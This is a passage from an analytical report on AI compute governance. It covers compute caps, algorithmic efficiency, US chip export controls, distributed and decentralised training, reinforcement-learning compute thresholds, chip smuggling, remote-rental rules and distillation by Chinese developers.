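The caps could be more restrictive than they look. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the large-scale tests that later convince developers to adopt a method. The compute behind new discoveries was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical discovery in 2028 would need roughly 1,000 H100s. But Barnett acknowledged that researchers under a cap would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

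The count also weights every innovation equally. A cap that blocks half the innovations could prevent most of the progress or very little of it, depending on which half it blocks.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Sanderson and colleagues tried to measure the value of individual innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute a baseline method needs to reach the same result. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for the mixture of experts. They judged that both pay off mainly in large training runs, and called such advances compute-dependent. Advances that seemed to help at any scale had gains of only about 1.7.

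They then tested several methods on two small language models, with about 50 million and about 110 million weights. In the table, a number below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Expected to need scale? | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token refers to only some earlier ones) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (the shared record from 2019) | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
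| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values in a steady range) | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods improved with model size, as expected, but neither beat the baseline in either model. The methods that should have helped equally at every size lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. So the experiment only weakly supports the idea that some advances work equally well at any scale. Sanderson and colleagues had little money for compute and stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full run would have taken about 600,000. Methods that mainly speed up early learning would look better in such a short test. The team did not test the mixture of experts.

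Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier study's estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing well-known improvements from a small modern model, they could account for a less than 10-fold gain. Adding estimates from other papers brought the total to less than 100-fold. They suspected that the remaining gains appeared only in larger training runs.

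To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the main type of language model before the transformer, at a range of sizes. In both, the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute C. Write the old method's error as A × C^(−a) and the new one's as B × C^(−b). If the new method uses compute C, the old one needs (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a) to match it. Dividing by C gives the gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

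If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. The other improvements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a typical notable run in 2023, gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

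This is a long extrapolation from experiments that began at around 10^16 FLOP and whose largest transformer had 29 million weights. A small error in either exponent would change the result considerably, and more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs look better. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier figure of 22,000. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, could explain some of that gap.

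They concluded that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is more consistent with Barnett's result than it first appears, because the transformer took little hardware to invent but developers needed far more to get its full benefit. A cap might therefore let researchers discover such a method but prevent anyone from using it at the scale where it matters most. Researchers could also miss the method's value, because one that looks mediocre in small tests may never be tested at a larger scale.

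This effect makes little difference to DeepSeek today. V3's training run was about 250 times larger than the 2023 level in the calculation, big enough to benefit from every advance in the study. Small covert groups could benefit too, because the draft treaty described earlier would let anyone run up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, which is close to the scale where Gundlach and colleagues found the large gains. The effect would slow these groups only if the next important advances also need much larger runs.

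### Did the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

After V3's release, Brookings suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI. American developers were also becoming more efficient, so the test is whether restricted developers improved faster than they would have without the controls.

A standard way to estimate this is to compare how much efficiency changed in two groups. Suppose that over two years American companies cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of nine, and Chinese companies cut it by a factor of twelve. If the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, the restriction made the Chinese companies about a third more efficient than they would have been without it.

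No study has made this comparison, and it would be hard to do. Several of the most important Chinese companies have no record from before the controls, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, after the first controls. American companies, the comparison group, read DeepSeek's papers and soon benefit from Chinese discoveries, which hides part of any effect. Researchers would also have to count experiments, smuggled and rented chips, and the compute behind any model used for distillation. It is also unclear when the controls began to matter, because the Foundation for American Innovation says they took full effect only in October 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek released V3.

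Comparing companies within China might work better. Some had large stocks of American chips when the rules tightened, while others had few. If scarcity causes efficiency, the companies with few chips should have improved their algorithms faster. Those companies may also have had less money and less experienced staff, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

Jin and colleagues have come closest to a causal study. They searched AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms linked to saving compute, in six areas, including training cost, memory and compression. For each area, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and compared the difference with its level in the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China's count rose relative to America's in several areas.

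The number of efficiency papers can rise without any change in research priorities. Suppose China and America each publish 1,000 AI papers a quarter, a tenth of them about efficiency. If China's total doubles and America's grows by 20%, China gains a lead of 80 efficiency papers, although the share in both countries is still a tenth. China's AI research was in fact growing rapidly, so comparing the share of papers about efficiency would have been more convincing. The study also could not show whether the papers made any model more efficient.

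The second part of the study measured how often developers copied AI software projects in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers counted as Chinese and by 0.012 among those counted as American. But the researchers assigned developers to a country by the hour at which they made the copy, so a programmer in Berlin or Delhi would also be counted as Chinese or American. One of the four events was a law that mainly subsidised American chip factories. More copying might show greater interest in software that people can run themselves, but it does not measure efficiency. Jin and colleagues claimed only that their results were "consistent with" a response to the controls.

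Evidence from the chip industry is even less direct. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. A company that loses a supplier may well spend more to replace it, so we can't infer from this study whether AI developers found better algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists whether constraints increase creativity as a research question.

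The controls do seem to have caused some economising, and DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow connections is the best example. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to the constraints they face. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits DeepSeek with genuine breakthroughs but also blames early failures in how the United States applied the controls. The wider claim that scarcity made Chinese algorithms improve faster than American ones has very little support, and the origins of V3's main methods count against it.

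### An efficient model can still be easy to find

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute that triggers the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. A regulator who relied only on those thresholds would have missed one of the most capable models of its time, which is good evidence that fixed thresholds go out of date. But DeepSeek published both the model and its methods, so V3 is no evidence that efficient developers are hard to find.

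How quickly that happens depends on the rate of progress. Compute needs fall tenfold in about two years at the threefold annual rate used earlier, and in about three years at the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Even the slower rate may overstate progress for a developer who cannot use more compute, because part of the measured progress came from growing training runs. In their example, a mixture-of-experts model always needs half the compute of a dense transformer, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers train larger versions.

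The shortage of good chips has made some Chinese sites more conspicuous. Epoch AI estimates that the chips at Horinger draw about 170 megawatts. The same computing would take roughly 100 megawatts at the power use of the H100 cluster described earlier. Huawei had to build with a bulkier product, unlike smugglers under Prohibition, who moved to a more compact one. Epoch AI calculates that even if, in 2028, Huawei smuggled ten times China's own supply of the memory its chips depend on, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

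Cottier and Bye studied Horinger without needing anyone's permission. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove and worked out how much power the buildings could use. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours around the fans suggested that the equipment was running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the result does not show what anyone was training. A more efficient algorithm would not have changed any of these measurements.

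The controls may also have made Chinese supercomputer owners more secretive. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese systems often led to American sanctions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that China probably began to release less information for this reason, and that later chip controls may have added to the secrecy. The number of Chinese systems added to its database fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. If restrictions did cause this secrecy, they did so by making publicity risky, and owners could withhold information without better algorithms.

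Efficiency helps concealment most when a developer can start from someone else's model. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distil it. Training the large Qwen student model on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in four days, and satellites could not detect so small an operation. But Alibaba had already used thousands of times as much compute to train the original Qwen model and had published its weights, without which the small run would have been useless.

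Jin and colleagues think the controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models openly, because open models reduce dependence on foreign technology. If so, restrictions could make small, hidden projects easier even if they do not improve anyone's algorithms. The evidence that the controls had this effect is mixed. China promoted open-source software before the controls, and Meta published the Llama weights even though it had no shortage of chips. Alibaba, which the controls still cover, has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

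## Would training spread across many sites, or move to stages the rules do not count?

A training run can escape a regulator's notice without using less compute. The developer can spread the computing across many sites, as Ball expected would happen wherever a rule counts compute site by site, or get more of the model's ability from stages after the initial training on text. Developers already do both, so we have some evidence about whether restrictions are the reason.

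### Why the chips sit together

In each step of training, every chip works on part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results before starting on the next batch. They update each other several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Cables inside a data centre carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips, while a typical home connection uploads less than a hundredth of a gigabyte a second.

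Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange of updates would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange updates much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave each site its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. The method repeats four steps:

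1. All k sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, usually 500, and ends with its own weights, θi.
3. Each site sends in the difference between its starting and final weights, and the system averages them: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θi).
4. The system uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result to every site.

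Averaging the copies without momentum worked poorly. With momentum, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 across eight sites, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute, in which the sites exchanged updates at every step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. DiLoCo therefore did slightly better while sending a 500th as much data.

These models were small, the largest with 400 million weights. Even with a 500-fold saving, the V3-sized run would take ten years over home connections, so later projects also compress the updates.

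Spreading a run across more sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, training on 10,000 sites would take about six times as many FLOP as training on one, but nobody has tried it at that scale.

### Large companies run short of power

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* separates two practices that people often confuse. It calls training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" when many contributors pool their hardware with no central coordinator. The techniques overlap, but the people using them have different motives and pose different problems for regulators.

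The large companies' main motive for spreading training across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projects training clusters of 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest American power plant can supply. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid were already taking over 55 months. A company can get power sooner by building several smaller data centres where the grid has spare capacity.

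Epoch AI worked through a 10-gigawatt example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, while the chips would need about five seconds to process each batch. Training would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build. The sites would not need DiLoCo, because the fibre could carry a full exchange of updates after every batch.

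Nobody has built the network these calculations describe, but companies have taken steps towards one. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (November 2026) reported that power and cooling limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link them across regions.

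Google's second motive is that chips break. The run that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team addressed this problem by letting groups of chips carry on when another group fails. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 13 seconds. The chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single group and 86% of the time when divided into 16 groups. Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

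None of this looks like an attempt to escape a rule. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power, because a single campus is simpler to run and can use training methods that need constant communication. Companies are also planning sites of several gigawatts, which they would not do if they wanted to avoid attention.

Spreading training across many sites would not make it much harder for regulators to monitor. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example would draw 300 megawatts, well above the 170 or so at Huawei's Horinger data centre, which Cottier and Bye studied from satellite images. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips. It would have more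 trouble tracking a customer who rents from several cloud companies at once, since each company sees only its own part of the job. Heim and Pilz suggested that cloud companies share information about large customers.

### Pooling other people's hardware

Decentralised projects want to train large models without owning a large data centre, and to offer an alternative to the few companies that own one. Start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. That is about a third of the cost of the whole network in Epoch AI's example.

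*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest public run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave at any time. Software scored each participant's updates, partly to catch people who copied others' work, and a blockchain coordinated the rewards. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse on some other tests. The project had therefore roughly matched an open model released in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

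Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, reported a run in July that relied mostly on consumer graphics chips. Some 330 contributed machines, each holding only part of the model, trained 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same total computing power would have, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same work.

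The table compares these runs with Prime Intellect's first model and two models from ordinary data centres. The FLOP figures for the three pooled runs use the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Pooled | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Pooled | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
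| Pluralis-8B (the Agora run, July 2026) | Pooled | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/19,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | One company | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1/150 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | One company | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

The gap between Covenant-72B and today's frontier is probably wider than its gap to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence, however, would have required inspectors to approve the run and would have banned one twice as large. Pooled training therefore matters much sooner under a very low cap than under any rule now in force.

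Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Progress since 2024 looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 16 months earlier, so the record for decentralised compute grew a little less than fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't show the gap closing.

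Epoch AI looked at earlier projects that pooled computers to judge how far these networks could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their machines to simulate proteins, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is enough to pass the EU's threshold, though simulating proteins is very different from training a model. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI thinks pooled training at the frontier is technically feasible but doubts that anyone will gather enough hardware this decade. Bitcoin miners earn money directly from their machines, and a training network would have to offer its contributors something comparable.

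Prime Intellect's choices support that doubt. It had hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025 using decentralised methods, but it used a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger project late that year.

So far, the decentralised projects are also easy to find, because they have to advertise for contributors. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, published a dashboard of its run and used a gatekeeping program to decide which machines could join. A regulator who wanted to stop the run would have known which company to contact. Some developers want to build a network with no gatekeeper, which would be much harder to stop, but no training project had achieved this by mid-2025.

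In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, Rahman (2026) warns that developers might spread out their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring rules written for large clusters. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds based on a cluster's memory as well as its compute.

### Learning from attempts, and thinking for longer

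When governments first chose compute thresholds, developers spent nearly all of a model's training compute on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Since 2024 they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and software scores each attempt, for instance by checking a mathematical answer. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem at length before they answer.

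Further training of an existing model can add a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 took. The score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 39% to 80%. Adding that 5% to V3's total still leaves it at about a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator could therefore count every operation correctly and see almost no sign in the total that the model had improved so much.

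Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is generating attempts, and the machines that do this do not need to exchange updates with each other. They download a version of the model, which can be a few steps out of date, and send back text. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which combined the output of more than 800 machines. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause.

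If reinforcement learning takes up most of a frontier run, large companies might need fewer giant sites and less fibre between them. An article in Transformer describes this as the most likely way for distributed training to become a problem for regulators. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned in the article that nobody yet understood reinforcement learning well enough to be sure. The total number of chips would not fall, so tracking who owns them would still work.

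A finished model can also do better if it generates more reasoning before it answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight in use. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^13 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The weights and training compute are the same in both cases, but the extra operations are needed for each new answer.

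### What the thresholds count now

The laws now in force count more than pretraining compute, although *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes legal thresholds as resting on it. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. Under a recital in the AI Act, this includes methods meant to improve the model before its release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning before release fits that description, and California's law names it. Neither threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer questions.

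Reinforcement learning is therefore not a legal loophole in either place, but it makes the total compute harder to check. An inspector who multiplies the number of weights in a model by its training tokens will miss the compute used for attempts that the model generated and the developer discarded. In a run like INTELLECT-2, counting only the weight updates would capture a fifth of the compute. An inspector who knew about all the chips could count all of it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. These omissions matter more as reinforcement learning grows. When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining.

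Run-time reasoning leaves a gap in the rules, because a model that falls below a threshold at release may become more capable later if users let it think for longer. The European Commission can deal with this by designating models that fall below the threshold, but officials would first have to test them with plenty of thinking time.

### Regulation or returns

The timing suggests that regulation did not cause the move to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024, and reported that its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. The EU's duties took effect eleven months later and California's sixteen months later. The 2023 US order was already in force, but it only required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and OpenAI would have gained little by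 avoiding a report.

Companies also kept making their training runs larger. Grok 4 used about 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's. A company using reinforcement learning to stay below a legal threshold would have kept its total compute below it too. R1 shows a much simpler motive for using reinforcement learning, which doubled a score with 5% more compute. Few other uses of that compute could have done the same.

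Export controls may have contributed to the shift in China from pretraining towards reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Generating long chains of reasoning depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which was the H20's strength, so Chinese developers who could buy H20s but not H100s had an extra reason to make that shift. But OpenAI, which faced no such restriction, made it first, and nobody has measured whether Chinese developers shifted further than American ones.

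A compute cap could change these incentives. Developers who could not legally train a larger model would still want a better one, and letting a model reason for longer is an established way to improve its results. Drinkers and drug users mostly turned to substitutes that already existed, and the nearest existing substitute for training compute would be run-time compute. Run-time compute also needs chips, so large-scale use would stay visible in data centres, but inspectors could infer less about a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

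Of the caps proposed so far, Aguirre's limits how fast a model may run, to 10^20 operations per second. This limit is loose, since a model like V3 could generate more than a billion tokens per second without reaching it, counting operations alone.

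## Who goes on working when chips are restricted, and can they be found?

Under American chip controls, some Chinese companies comply and buy Chinese chips, some rent American chips in other countries, and some buy smuggled ones. Small groups, in China and elsewhere, need few chips because they build on models that larger companies have released. A government could also run a secret programme on chips it already owns. These developers have access to very different amounts of compute, and some are much easier to find than others.

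ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced. Most of this compute comes from Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rest comes from smuggled chips and legal imports.

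### Smuggled chips

CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute, not counting what its companies rent abroad. Epoch AI combined two methods. One adds up the chips that court cases and news reports say went missing from the legal supply chain, discounts the total for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scales it up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market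 dealers in China by the amount each probably sells.

Estimates of total smuggling depend most on the share that investigators notice. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those chips reached China, the true total is about 175,000 if investigators notice 80% of all smuggling, and 1.4 million if they notice 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI considered rates across that range and settled on a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

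The table compares the main estimates. They agree fairly well but are not independent, because ChinaTalk's 2025 figure builds on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for counting dealers.

| Year | Estimate by | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
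| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

According to Epoch AI, the average smuggled chip was about 80% more powerful in 2025 than in 2024, because smugglers had begun to carry Nvidia's new B200s. The ban probably explains little of this change, since Nvidia's legal customers were also moving to the B200. But the change is consistent with the iron law of prohibition, because a smuggler who can hide only a limited number of boxes does better with stronger chips.

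Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Taiwan and south-east Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to fool auditors. The indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth arriving in China. Later that month, the authorities arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

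The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed they were. He said the chips reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had complied with the law and found no proof against Megaspeed. But AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Huang said Megaspeed's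 staff seemed not to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes.

In this case the authorities were slow to act on their suspicions. Huang learned of the government's investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026.

Penalties have also been small compared with the trade. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. Of that, $252 million came from one case that involved chipmaking equipment, not AI chips.

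More is publicly known about the sellers than about the buyers. Dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one mentioned an order of 2,000. A broker arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. If those were H100s running at 30% of their top speed, they could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just over five months. Smuggling can therefore supply a serious developer, though at prices that may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

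### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent most of the chips it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states. But a foreign data centre could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

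Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, rented the chips in Norway from a British company, Nscale, through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The arrangement was hard for outsiders to notice, but an inspector could have learned from Nscale's records how many chips Spring was using.

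The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

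"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. ByteDance's chips in Norway total roughly six times that limit.

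A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could still repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in less than six months, but would need about 17 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Renting at several sites would not help if they were networked to work as a unit, because the rule adds linked data centres together. This closes the most obvious version of the loophole Ball described. It is less clear how the rule would treat a company that rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and has them generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which requires little communication between sites. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding sites together as important subjects for public comment.

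### What happened after the rule

Early reports from anonymous insiders support the view that restrictions slow development. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may have to wait until 2027.

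Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said publicly that the company's next model would take longer to train and called the restrictions "unfortunate" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad but said it was still assessing the effects (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). These are all predictions made within weeks of the rule.

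Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to shift part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia hardware and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to sources cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that Tencent is considering shifting up to half of its budget.

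There is also slight evidence that chip restrictions push developers towards more efficient designs. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. But Z.AI released it four days after the rule took effect, so the company must have developed the design before then. Other pressures, including the older controls, may have encouraged the work.

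The main argument against the rule rests on the shift to Chinese chips. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told a House committee in April that chip controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. Lau made a similar prediction about the November rule, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026). So did Chinese analysts quoted by the state-run Global Times in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, though one of them conceded that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines. Chinese chips had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Part of that change followed directly from the US ban on the best competing products.

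Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares strict enforcement with a policy that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. The table gives its projections of the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
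| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in either column. But if it caused Chinese chip output to grow quickly rather than slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have had a larger lead for only a few years. Rhodium did not estimate how much enforcement would speed up Chinese production, and Chinese leaders have wanted their own chip industry for decades.

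The November rule has a drawback for monitoring. A Chinese company that rents chips in Norway or Malaysia leaves records with a cloud provider that American officials can put pressure on. If the company moves the same work to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, those officials lose the records and any power to switch the chips off. The rule may well reduce the total amount of AI development but make what remains harder for American officials to inspect. Rhodium's alternative would keep the records but also give Chinese developers more compute.

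### Learning from other companies' models

Distillation is another way for a company short of chips to keep up. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange yielded only 250 tokens, the total would be 4 billion, about the amount that Epoch AI says is enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. According to Kyle Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them.

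He thinks these campaigns do not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. But the campaigns seem to matter. One of The Business Times' sources blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and the model was already late before the November rule could have had much effect.

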